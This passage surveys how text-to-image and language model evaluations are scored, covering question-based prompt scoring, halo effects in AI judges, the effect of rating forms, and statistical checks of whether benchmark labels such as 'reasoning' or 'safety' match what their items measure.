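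A scoring rule can specify how to handle such cases, but a judge may still let one quality affect the rating for another. Most experiments on this problem use text, not images.

### Five questions about a cat

In 2023, Yushi Hu, Benlin Liu and colleagues published TIFA, an early method that splits an image prompt into questions. As *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes it, a language model writes questions and expected answers from the prompt, and a vision-language model then answers the questions by looking at the image. The score is the share of questions answered as expected.

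One of their example prompts asks for a cartoon cat, dressed as a professor, writing a book called "what if a cat wrote a book". It yields five questions. Suppose that an image meets every requirement except that the animal is a dog:

| Question | "The cat" taken to mean the animal shown | "The cat" taken literally | With a dependency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a cat? | No | No | No |
| Is the cat a cartoon? | Yes | No | Not asked |
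| Is the cat dressed as a professor? | Yes | No | Not asked |
| Is the cat writing a book? | Yes | No | Not asked |
| Is the book's title right? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 or 0.2 |

The first two columns differ only in how the vision-language model interprets "the cat". The Davidsonian Scene Graph, which Jaemin Cho, Yushi Hu and colleagues published later in 2023, removes this ambiguity by recording which questions depend on others. If there is no cat, the method drops the questions about the cat's style, clothes and activity.

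A scorer still has to decide how to count a dropped question. If the scorer removes it from the total, the dog image gets one out of two. If the scorer counts it as a failure, as in Tencent's WeGenBench, the image gets one out of five. The first choice is better for diagnosis, because it doesn't lower the model's clothing score when the error was in the animal. The second is better for predicting whether the user will be satisfied, because a user who wanted a cat has little use for a dog, even if its jacket is right.

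Splitting a prompt into questions also introduces errors. For a prompt about a bridge with no cars on it, the question-writing model generated a question about whether there were cars. People who rated the images from 1 to 5 gave full marks to three of the four image models, but those three scored only 0.5 when people answered the generated questions, because the question about cars was badly written.

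Wiles and colleagues reduced such errors in their own method, also called Gecko. It marks the words in a prompt that an image can show, writes a question for each, and discards questions that the prompt doesn't support. It also uses the probability of each answer instead of a yes or no. On prompts from existing collections, these changes raised the correlation between the method's scores and people's 1–5 ratings from 0.32 to 0.51. Discarding unsupported questions brought the largest gain.

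### Many test points in one request

More recent benchmarks often use test points written in advance and have a stronger model judge them all together. *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with 600 prompts from scenarios such as film, illustration and design. Each prompt has between one and ten test points, drawn from 27 narrow categories. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro receives the image, the prompt and a description of every test point, and returns a yes or no for each, with a reason. The score for a category is the share of its test points that the images satisfy.

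The category scores show weaknesses that don't appear in the overall score. On short English prompts, ByteDance's Seedream 3.0 leads DALL·E 3 by about 10 points overall (79.0 to 69.2) but trails it by about 7 on grammar, which covers negation, pronouns and consistency. This is consistent with ByteDance's finding, from different prompts and a different judge, that Seedream handled negation badly.

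Longer prompts don't lower these scores the way they lower whole-prompt scores. Qwen-Image scored 78.8 on the short versions of the English prompts and 83.9 on the long versions, while GPT-4o scored about 93 on both. One reason is that a single error fails one test point, however long the prompt is. Another is that the long versions have extra test points, many of them about attributes such as colour, which models tend to get right.

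UniGenBench++ has no explicit rule for test points that depend on one another. Every test point gets a 0 or a 1 and counts towards the total, so Gemini has to decide whether a dog in a professor's jacket satisfies a requirement about a cat's clothes. Wang and colleagues call the assessments independent, but Gemini writes them one after another in the same response, so an early verdict could influence a later one. Repeating some of the judgements with each test point in a separate request would check for this. Wang and colleagues also trained a free judge model on 300,000 of Gemini's evaluations, and it would learn any halo effect along with the correct verdicts.

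### How the rating form changes the ranking

People's ratings also depend on what the form asks them to do. Wiles and colleagues collected more than 100,000 ratings of images from four models, using four forms, or templates:

- A rating from 1 to 5 for how well the image matches the prompt.
- A mark for each word of the prompt, showing whether the image depicts it.
- Yes-or-no answers to questions generated with the Davidsonian method.
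- A choice between two images side by side.

They used two sets of about 1,000 prompts. One mixes prompts from existing collections, including captions and prompts that people had typed into image generators. For the other, they chose skills and sub-skills first and had a language model write most of the prompts to fit. The table gives the average scores of four models, all of them now old, on the mixed set, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

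| Image model | Word by word | 1–5 rating | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Muse | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Imagen | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.84 |

Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes second and Imagen last on two of the forms, and they swap places on the third. Including the side-by-side choices makes the reversal between Imagen and Muse even clearer. Muse is significantly better when judged word by word, the 1–5 ratings and the yes-or-no questions show no significant difference, and people who compare the images directly prefer Imagen.

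On the prompts built around skills, Muse ranked ahead of Imagen and Stable Diffusion 1.5 ranked last on all four rating forms. Wiles and colleagues suggest that skills such as colour and shape are hard to generate but easy to judge. If so, realistic prompts not only make failures harder to trace but also make the result depend more on the rating form. A request for "a futuristic sculpture", for example, leaves each rater to decide what counts as futuristic.

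The more detailed forms were also more consistent. Wiles and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance. Agreement on side-by-side choices fell below 0.5 in six of twelve comparisons, while agreement on the word-by-word form ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 on the mixed prompts. But consistent ratings don't always match people's preferences. Even on prompts selected for high agreement, the ratings of single images predicted the side-by-side choice only about 70 percent of the time.

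### Damaging one quality on purpose

A direct test for halo effects is to change one quality of an output, leave the rest alone, and see which ratings change. *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied this test to 1,000 short texts, including summaries of news stories and conversations. GPT-4 made 18 kinds of edit, each aimed at one quality, and GPT-3.5 then rated the original and edited versions on 11 criteria.

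In one example, the original summary reports that Josh wants a tablet and that Brian thinks other brands are better than Apple. In the edited version, Brian recommends Apple. This contradicts the conversation, but the grammar is as good as before.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average ratings fell for three kinds of edit. Ideally, each edit would lower only the rating for the quality it damages.

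| Edit | Quality it damages | Grammar | Coherence | Freedom from contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | Grammar | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in a different order | Coherence | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Conflicting facts | Freedom from contradiction | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 |

A false statement lowered the grammar rating three-quarters as much as it lowered the rating it was meant to affect. Reordering the sentences hardly affected any rating, including coherence. GPT-3.5 therefore penalized contradictions on criteria where they were irrelevant, and missed damage to coherence even when rating coherence.

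These edits could have affected criteria they weren't meant to change, which would justify some of the extra score changes. To check, Hu and colleagues asked 40 people which criteria each kind of edit should affect. When given detailed definitions, people gave answers that matched the researchers' expectations 94.4 percent of the time. The extra score changes therefore came mostly from the judge model rather than from careless editing.

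GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at detecting the intended damage, but worse at keeping the other ratings unchanged. Telling the models to consider only the stated criterion, list errors first, or check their own answers brought slight and unstable improvements. The models remained oversensitive to grammar and contradictions even when the researchers left the criterion blank, which suggests that they looked for such errors by default.

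*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven newer judges with minimal edits in four domains. Some edits changed only the register, such as formality, while others changed what the text claimed. On scales where 1 is ideal, the judges scored 0.945 for ignoring irrelevant changes but only 0.319 for responding to relevant ones. They were better at detecting edits that broadened a claim than edits that worded it more strongly.

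Those judges gave overall verdicts, not separate ratings, but the result still matters for testing halo effects. A judge that ignores most changes will leave the unrelated ratings alone and so seem free of halo effects. A fair test has to confirm that the intended rating changes and the others don't.

### Irrelevant information about the same text

An experimenter can also leave the text unchanged and add information about it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) adds a sentence to descriptions of business models, naming a famous investor, a famous entrepreneur or an unknown person as a backer. The famous names shifted the model's ratings by 12 to 13 percentage points. This resembles a halo effect, but some of the shift may not be an error, because an investor's support could be weak evidence that a business is sound.

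Such information can raise some ratings while lowering others. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judge models rated proposals labeled as their own work or someone else's. The labels raised ratings for novelty and excitement but lowered those for feasibility. A designer who looked only for ratings rising together would underestimate this bias, because the increases and decreases partly cancel out in the average.

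### Asking about one criterion at a time

A common precaution is to send a separate request for each criterion. *LLM Judges as Raters* tested this with six inexpensive models and student essays that have five sub-scores. Because a good essay may deserve high marks on all five, the study removed the estimated effects of essay quality and judge severity before measuring the correlation among the sub-scores. Separate requests lowered the median remaining correlation across the six models from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of them. Both conditions used the same essays, so the difference comes from the judging.

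The measured size of a halo effect depends heavily on the calculation. For the same trained human raters, the remaining correlation ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the statistical model included only people, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also included the AI judges. Comparing figures from different studies therefore can't show whether AI judges are more prone to halo effects than people.

The most recent evidence on whether judges can rate criteria separately is mixed. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 rate 1,600 news summaries for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance, with one criterion per request. Three experts and a group of crowd workers had already rated the summaries. The crowd workers gave nearly interchangeable ratings on all four criteria, while the experts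 distinguished between them. Both AI judges were closer to the experts, although they didn't group the criteria in the same way.

The researchers also looked inside the two models for features that were more active for summaries the experts had rated well, or for those they had rated badly. Feature sets selected for the same criterion from two halves of the data overlapped by 86 percent in Gemma and 83 percent in Qwen. For two different criteria, the overlap was 62 percent in Gemma and 40 percent in Qwen. The models therefore process the criteria differently, rather than basing all four scores on a single overall assessment.

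Their ratings could still be poor. The experts' median fluency score was 5 for 86 percent of the summaries, but Gemma matched their score on only 13 percent and usually scored lower. Haldar and colleagues suggest that their instructions to the judge may have contributed, because they penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. If so, the low scores reflect a stricter definition of fluency than the experts used, rather than a halo effect.

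*ImagenWorld* (2026) compares an AI judge's ratings of images with people's ratings on four criteria. The correlations range from 0.57 for content coherence to 0.70 for relevance to the prompt, about as high as those between human raters. But this agreement doesn't prove that the judge rates each criterion separately. If images that follow the prompt also tend to look better, a judge could give an image the same mark on every criterion and still agree fairly well with people on each one.

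### A trade-off in the images or a halo in the judge

Scores on two dimensions can be correlated because the qualities go together or because the judge mixes them up. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.74 between ratings for data integrity and correct execution across 210 attempts at consulting tasks. This could be because bad data causes bad calculations, or because a grader who finds bad data becomes suspicious of the calculations too.

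*Trade-offs in Image Generation*, a 2025 computer-vision conference paper by Zhang, Xie and colleagues, presents TRIG-Bench, a benchmark for studying such links directly. It covers ten dimensions, including realism, style and the correct relations between objects. Its 40,200 prompts are divided into 132 subsets, each testing one pair of dimensions in one of three tasks: generating an image from text, editing an image, or placing a given subject in a new image. A prompt in one subset might combine a style with a spatial arrangement, such as a comic-style castle to the left of a river.

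In one example, the image model Janus-Pro is asked to draw a couple walking hand in hand, with the man on the left. One image has the positions right but looks unrealistic, scoring 0.70 for relations and 0.25 for realism. Another swaps the man and the woman but looks more realistic, scoring 0.44 for relations and 0.76 for realism. A halo effect tends to move both ratings in the same direction, so it can't easily explain this pair. But two selected images don't prove a trade-off, since a model whose realism and accuracy vary independently will sometimes produce such a pair.

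Zhang and colleagues sort the links into four types by plotting the two scores for every image in a subset. "Synergy" means that at least 80 percent of the images score high on both, and "bottleneck" that at least half score low on both. "Tilt" means that one side of a fitted line has at least 1.5 times as many points as the other. "Dispersion" covers remaining pairs with a correlation of 0.7 or less. These labels don't explain what causes the pattern of scores. A correlation of 0.6 would count as dispersion, even though the two scores tend to rise together.

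The scoring formula can also make scores on different dimensions rise and fall together. The judge, Qwen2.5-VL, considers one dimension at a time and assigns probabilities to ratings such as good, medium and bad. With these ratings worth 1, 0.5 and 0, the formula takes their probability-weighted average, then multiplies it by the highest single probability as a measure of confidence. If the judge gives an image a 60 percent chance of being good, 30 percent medium and 10 percent bad, the weighted average is 0.75, but the final score is 0.75 × 0.6, or 0.45. An image that is certainly medium gets 0.50, which is higher even though the first image is probably better. If some pictures are hard to judge on every dimension, this penalty for uncertainty lowers all their scores, even when the qualities being judged are unrelated.

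Zhang and colleagues also used their maps of these links to adjust image models. One model, Sana, rose from 0.57 to 0.60 on realism and from 0.63 to 0.67 on relations. If both can improve together, any trade-off between them isn't a fixed limit. However, the same judge measured the improvement, so the higher scores could partly reflect images that suit that judge better. The researchers compared the judge with ten people on 100 images per task, which tests whether its ratings are accurate but not whether its errors on one dimension are linked to those on another.

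Four kinds of evidence would help separate the two causes:

| Test | If the link is in the images | If the link is in the judging |
|---|---|---|
| Edit one quality and keep the other fixed | The other rating stays the same | The other rating moves |
| Have different judges rate each dimension | The link remains | The link weakens |
| Ask about each dimension in a separate request | The link remains | The link often weakens |
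| Measure one dimension without a judge, for example with a program that locates objects | The link remains | The link disappears or weakens |

Each comparison should use several images generated by the same model from the same prompt. Otherwise, easy prompts and strong models will raise both scores together, and the correlation between the scores will show only that some images are better overall.

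The second test can reverse a conclusion. In the earlier example, a halo effect turned a true correlation of −0.2 between accuracy and beauty into 0.14 in one judge's ratings. Suppose instead that one judge rates accuracy and another rates beauty, and that their halos are unrelated. The halos still raise the variance of each rating from 1 to 1.4 but no longer link the ratings, so the correlation is −0.2/1.4, or −0.14, and a developer would see the trade-off.

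Two judges can show the same halo effect, especially if they are versions of the same model or if both react to an obvious fault such as a deformed hand. Editing the image avoids that problem, but changing only one thing is harder in an image than in text. For example, moving the man to the other side of the woman also changes the shadows and the composition, so people would first have to confirm, without seeing the prompt, that the edited image is as realistic as the original.

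## Re-analysis of existing benchmarks: whether capability labels match what items measure

Even when a judge rates every quality separately, the scores can mislead if the questions don't test the skill they are labelled with. A developer who sees a low score for "logical reasoning" will work on the wrong thing if the questions mostly depend on knowledge or careful reading. Bean and colleagues reviewed the papers behind language benchmarks. Other researchers have examined the items directly, by rating what each item demands, disabling parts of a model to see which scores fall, or analysing how the scores of many models vary together. Nearly all of this work concerns language models.

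### Rating what each question demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, attention and understanding other minds, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it takes. The ratings are like a Q-matrix with levels in place of zeros and ones.

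Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+. In one story, Anne moves Sally's marble without Sally knowing, so Sally looks for it where she left it. A question about where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), the share of people who would succeed falls by a roughly constant factor with each step up a scale.

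The scale for the amount of work accounts for the greater chance of error in longer tasks, as in long image prompts. Ten easy additions marked as a single pass or fail need no more mathematical ability than one, but a model is more likely to make a mistake somewhere in the ten. Without this scale, a designer would read that failure as weaker arithmetic and underestimate the model.

GPT-4o produced the nearly 290,000 ratings. To check them, five people rated a sample and then agreed on a consensus. GPT-4o's ratings correlated with their consensus at 0.86 on average, so it applies the scales much as people do. But a rating is a judgement about what a question appears to need, and a model may answer the question another way, such as by recalling a similar one from its training data.

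Zhou and colleagues find two common faults in benchmarks. Some lack *specificity*, because their questions make heavy demands on abilities that the label doesn't mention. Civil Service Examination, for example, is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on most of the other abilities, the main exceptions being spatial reasoning and verbal expression. Other benchmarks, such as three tests of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA), lack *sensitivity*, because their questions cover too narrow a range of difficulty.

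Two benchmarks with the same label can also differ greatly in difficulty. *ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the research, reports that the same model can score above 90 percent on one "reasoning" test and below 15 percent on a more demanding one.

### How a model gets an ability profile

Zhou and colleagues also use the ratings to measure a model's abilities. For knowledge of natural science, they group questions by their level on the natural science scale and leave out any question rated higher on another scale. They then calculate the model's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

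Llama 3.1 405B has an ability score of 4.3 on this scale, based on about 3,800 questions, of which it answers 62 percent correctly. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest questions would lower that average to below 40 percent, but the success rate at each level would stay the same, and so would the ability score. Adding other models to the study wouldn't change the score either. Repeating the process for all 18 scales gives the model's ability profile.

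However, the profile doesn't fully separate the abilities. A question with level 4 for both logic and science counts towards both curves, so a model that is weak in science can get a lower score for logic. Suppose two models each meet a level-4 logic demand 90 percent of the time, and half of the level-4 logic questions also need level-4 science. One model meets the science demand 90 percent of the time and the other 30 percent. If success on the two demands is independent, the models pass 86 and 59 percent of these questions, although they are equally good at logic. Restricting the analysis to questions that need only one ability would avoid this problem, but Zhou and colleagues found very few such questions.

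Scores above 5 need particular caution because the battery has few questions that hard. The fit also gives half of its total weight to an artificial point at level 20, where the researchers assume that every model fails, so the highest scores depend partly on that assumption.

Even so, the profiles of the 15 models differ in plausible ways. Knowledge scores depend mostly on model size, while models trained to reason step by step do better on logic, mathematics and understanding minds. The result for understanding minds is less certain because only about 300 questions test that ability.

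### Predicting success on new questions

If the ratings capture what makes a question hard, they should help predict which questions a model will get right. One simple way to predict this is to compare the model's ability profile with the question's ratings. A model with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is 2 and the question demands 4.

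Zhou and colleagues use a more flexible method for their main predictions. For each model, they train a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on the model's past results, the question ratings and a measure of how hard each question is to answer correctly by guessing. The table compares the random forest with two alternatives that work from the text of the question. The scores are AUROC values. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a higher probability of success to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong, so random guessing scores 0.5.

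| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Whole benchmarks left out | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have the clearest advantage on unfamiliar benchmarks, where developers most need predictions. But the predictions also become less accurate there, more so for some models than for others. AUROC drops from 0.88 on familiar tasks to 0.83 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.85 to 0.71 for OpenAI's o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute some of the drop for strong models to a shortage of very hard questions.

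Good prediction supports the ratings as measures of difficulty, but it is weaker evidence that the 18 abilities are separate. The six most useful scales predict success almost as well as the full set. A random forest can also predict well from a logic rating that partly reflects knowledge, as long as the demands for logic and knowledge are correlated in new questions as they were in the training questions.

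### Disabling the parameters behind an ability

Besides rating the questions, researchers can damage a model and see which benchmark scores fall. *Benchmark Profiling* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2025) did this for ten abilities, including deduction, commonsense, and recall of facts.

For each ability, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions, then identified the model parameters that mattered most for answering them. They measured a parameter's importance by multiplying its value by the gradient of the model's error, which estimates how much the error would change if the parameter were set to zero. They then set the top 1.024 percent of parameters in the model's feed-forward layers to zero and tested the damaged model on ten benchmarks. They did not change the attention layers because damaging those made the model's text incoherent.

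The *ability impact score* is the share of the model's advantage over guessing that it loses:

Impact = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − accuracy of guessing)

A score of 0 means no loss, and 1 means the model does no better than chance. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Benchmark | Ability that the name or label suggests | Impact of disabling it | Largest impact |
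|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | Quantitative reasoning | 0.060 | Factual knowledge, 0.091 |
| CommonsenseQA | Commonsense and causal reasoning | 0.026 | Inductive reasoning, 0.064 |
| LogiQA | Deductive reasoning | 0.019 | Temporal and commonsense reasoning, both 0.033 |
| BIG-Bench Logical Deduction | Deductive reasoning | 0.068 | Quantitative reasoning, 0.069 |

Only the last benchmark depends on its named ability about as much as on any other. On CommonsenseQA, disabling commonsense does as little damage as disabling any of the ten abilities. This could mean that its questions need other abilities more, or that the method didn't find all the parameters involved in commonsense.

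Performance on coding benchmarks falls whichever ability the researchers disable, with impacts on HumanEval ranging from 0.05 to 0.33. Kim and colleagues conclude that coding needs a broad set of skills. But performance may fall because working code is easy to disrupt, since one wrong character can make a program fail. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen parameters would help distinguish between these explanations.

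Small differences in the impact scores deserve little weight because the published figures don't fully agree. For GSM8K, accuracy falls from 77.3 to 74.2 percent when the researchers disable quantitative reasoning. The formula gives an impact of 0.040 for that drop, but the published score is 0.060. For Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the impact calculated from the accuracies is 0.24, but the table of impact scores lists 0.070. Kim and colleagues report that disabling some abilities raises accuracy on LogiQA by 1 to 2 percentage points, but their impact scores correspond to a gain of less than 1 point.

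The researchers write that "perfect separation" of abilities "is neither feasible nor theoretically warranted", because theories of human intelligence treat abilities as correlated and complex skills as drawing on simpler ones. They aim for each set of questions to depend most strongly on one ability. Ten volunteers who labeled a sample of the questions chose the intended ability 92 percent of the time, although for one ability the figure was only 74 percent.

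*ADeLe v1.0*, a web page on the General Scales project, lists LogiQA as the source of the Civil Service Examination questions, so results on LogiQA can be compared with the ratings. Two very different methods therefore suggest that "logical reasoning" describes these questions poorly, though their results may differ on what the questions do need. The ratings appear to include some demand for knowledge, but disabling factual knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B didn't lower its LogiQA score.

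What a benchmark requires may also depend on the model. *RubricOpt* (2026) profiles the qualities that seven benchmarks require of two Qwen3 models, such as valid reasoning and completeness. The two models' profiles correlate at 0.95 on a test of truthfulness but at −0.75 on BIG-Bench Hard. If this result holds more widely, a label that describes one model's failures may not describe another's, even on the same questions.

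### Counting the independent signals

Both methods start with a list of abilities that researchers chose in advance. Researchers can also look for structure in score tables without such a list. If two benchmarks measure different things, some models should do well on one and badly on the other.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, use *effective dimensionality* to summarise how many independent signals a table contains. They first find the separate directions in which models' results vary, then combine the variances λ along those directions:

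ED = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

ED is 1 if all the variation lies in one direction and 3 if it is spread equally over three. For two standardised scores with correlation ρ, ED is 2/(1 + ρ²), which gives 2 for uncorrelated scores, 1.6 for a correlation of 0.5, and 1.04 for a correlation of 0.96.

The Open LLM Leaderboard gives six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models, but the effective dimensionality of those scores is only 1.7. BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions in 14 subjects, overlap the most. BIG-Bench Hard is presented as a test of reasoning and MMLU-Pro as a test of mostly knowledge, yet their scores correlate at 0.96. The correlation is between 0.88 and 0.97 in all seven groups of models that Sha and Zhao checked separately.

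Including both benchmarks in an average therefore gives extra weight to whatever they share. The ranking is also sensitive to how the scores are weighted. When Sha and Zhao weighted the six scores at random, a different model came first 38 percent of the time.

The number of labels in a benchmark is a poor guide to how many distinct signals its scores contain. MMLU-Pro has 14 subjects but an effective dimensionality of 1.1, and its maths and physics scores correlate at 0.99. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard has 20 categories and an effective dimensionality of 1.5. BigCodeBench has only one label, practical coding, but an effective dimensionality of 29.

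Much of that 29 is probably noise. Only eight or nine of BigCodeBench's dimensions exceed what Sha and Zhao found in shuffled data, and only two or three appear reliably when they split the models in half. Sha and Zhao therefore treat the measure as an upper limit and a quick check for redundancy. Low dimensionality isn't a fault in a test designed to measure one thing, such as the MATH benchmark, which has a dimensionality of 1.3.

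### Separating safety from reasoning

Score tables can also suggest what a benchmark measures, if its scores rise and fall with scores on benchmarks whose content is clearer. The research institute Ai2 took this approach to check safety benchmarks in *BenchMIRT* (2026), which covers 100 open-weight models, 16 benchmarks and more than 34,000 questions. Its statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and how strongly success on it depends on each of several abilities. Models of this kind are usually compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

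The program found two main dimensions without being given any grouping of the benchmarks. Ai2 identifies these dimensions as general reasoning and safety. The table shows how strongly some benchmark scores correlate with each dimension, regardless of sign.

| Benchmark | Intended subject | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Reasoning | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Reasoning | 0.94 | 0.20 |
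| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| XSTest | Refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP | Lacking dangerous knowledge | 0.89 | 0.21 |

One BBQ question is about a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi through an app. A model that can't keep track of who is who may give a wrong answer that looks like age prejudice. On WMDP, models with stronger reasoning score worse, because scores are higher when a model lacks or withholds dangerous information.

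Questions within a single benchmark can also measure different things. Of WildJailbreak's 2,250 prompts, 2,000 try to make a model do something harmful, and results on these follow the safety dimension. The other 250 are harmless requests that a model should accept, and results on them are more closely linked to reasoning. The same is true of HarmBench's copyright questions, such as requests for song lyrics. Reporting these groups separately would make both benchmarks more useful for diagnosis.

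The two dimensions help predict individual answers that Ai2 withheld. BenchMIRT predicts 79 percent of them correctly, compared with 70 percent for a method that uses only each model's average on the benchmark. However, the plain average is slightly better for ranking models.

Some of the correlations are built in, since the ability scores and benchmark scores come from the same answers. The number of dimensions also depends on which models and benchmarks the researchers include. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues found three factors, including strictness of refusal and truthfulness, across eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) analyses HarmBench alone and finds that one dimension isn't enough, but can't identify what the others represent. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang,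 Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn, as Jo and Wilson do, that AI benchmark data often differs from the human test data these methods were designed for.

### What a correlation of 0.96 leaves open

A high correlation between scores on BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro could mean that they measure the same ability, or that they measure two abilities that tend to improve together. Among children of different ages, for example, shoe size and reading ability are correlated because both increase with age. Similarly, language model developers who use more computing power and better data usually improve many skills at once.

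Suppose that each model's score on one test is G + A and on the other G + B. Here G is what the model gains on both tests from its size and training, while A and B are specific to two separate skills. If A and B are independent and vary equally, the correlation is:

ρ = var(G) / (var(G) + var(A))

When the variance of G is 24 times that of A, the correlation is 0.96. Among models with more similar training, the two variances might be equal, and the correlation between the same skills would then be 0.5.

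For a second pair of benchmarks on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the correlation changes sign depending on which models are included. Scores on MATH and MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, correlate at about +0.50 across all 4,576 models but at −0.64 in a selected group of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to the mixture of model sizes, but the correlation in the smaller group remains negative after they adjust for size. How developers trained those models, or how the researchers selected them, may also contribute.

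BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro provide stronger evidence of a shared ability, because their correlation stays high in every group, including 0.88 among models with at least 30 billion parameters. But those models differ in their data and training, so a common cause could still explain the correlation.

Even if two tests measured a single ability, their scores would not show why a particular model failed. A correlation of 0.96 describes how total scores vary across models, and models can get the same total by missing different questions. Even at this correlation, a model's two totals can differ. If the scores on each test have a standard deviation of 10 points, the gap between a model's two scores, after adjusting for the tests' average difficulty, has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. About one model in twenty would have a gap of more than 5.5 points.

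Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, describe a much larger mismatch in a single model. After further training, the model improved on nearly every benchmark, but its score on BIG-Bench Hard fell by 47 percent, to 25.1. It often gave the right answer and then kept writing, because a mistake in the training setup meant that it no longer learned when to stop. A developer who relied on what the benchmark usually measures would have wrongly suspected a loss of reasoning. Fixing the mistake, without changing the training data, raised the score to 66.4.

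*From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a model fails a reasoning question, the cause could be its reasoning, its memory, its attention, or a problem in coordinating them. Total scores don't show which of these caused the failure, but controlled comparisons like AgentCoMa's can help identify it.

Low correlations can mislead too, because two tests of the same skill may appear unrelated if each has few questions or if most models get nearly everything right. Noise can therefore look like a variety of skills, as with BigCodeBench's many unreliable dimensions.

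### Labels on clean and realistic tests

These results weaken the argument that a low score on a single-skill test identifies the skill at fault. GSM8K, LogiQA and BBQ each have a simple label, but their questions seem to require several abilities. A developer who compares a single-skill test with a realistic one is often comparing two tests that both measure a mix of skills, and the single-skill test may look easier to interpret only because it has fewer labels.

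However, most of these benchmarks use exam questions or short problems in ordinary language, which are far more complex than "a photo of three cats". Their faults therefore don't show that the simplest items mix skills as much. The volunteers' high agreement on Kim and colleagues' questions suggests that designers who try can make it fairly clear which skill a test mainly requires.

The most useful lesson for realistic prompts is to label and analyse each item, not only the benchmark as a whole. Once items have demand ratings, a developer can pick questions from different benchmarks that need a lot of logic but little knowledge, or the reverse. This works only if such questions exist, so designers have a reason to include prompts that need a lot of one skill but little of another that usually goes with it.

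Nobody has yet applied these checks to the prompts in Magic-Bench-377 or WeGenBench. Zhou and colleagues' scales cover only text, and *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) notes that the benchmarks used for the profiles include too little on images, long-term planning and tool use. A rater with suitable scales could still find missing labels on the image prompts. Analysing score tables would be harder because it requires results from many more image models than ByteDance scored.

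A developer can also test a label by training a model on the weakness it identifies. In a second case, Li and colleagues sorted a model's failed maths problems by the operations needed to solve them, such as counting cases or keeping track of constraints. They then trained the model on examples that required the combinations of operations it was weakest at, without changing the amount of training data. On the 2025 AIME, a US maths competition, the number of problems the model solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from two out of 30 (6.7 percent) to eight (26.7 percent). With so few problems, the size of the gain is uncertain, but training on the labeled weakness tests the diagnosis more directly than a correlation between scores does.

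## Comparisons with real use: whether realistic prompts predict it better

If training a model on a labeled weakness raises its score, that can confirm the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that the model serves users better. Designers of realistic benchmarks usually offer evidence that their prompts resemble the requests people make. They need separate evidence that higher scores predict better performance in real use.

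A benchmark could copy real requests word for word and still predict success badly. It might have too few requests to separate similar models, or its graders might penalise faults that users hardly notice, such as the slightly odd hands in ByteDance's images. A set of counting prompts could predict success well if models that count correctly also tend to satisfy customers. To test how well a benchmark predicts success, a researcher needs a measure of success from outside the benchmark, such as how much work employees finish with each model.

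### How many requirements real requests contain

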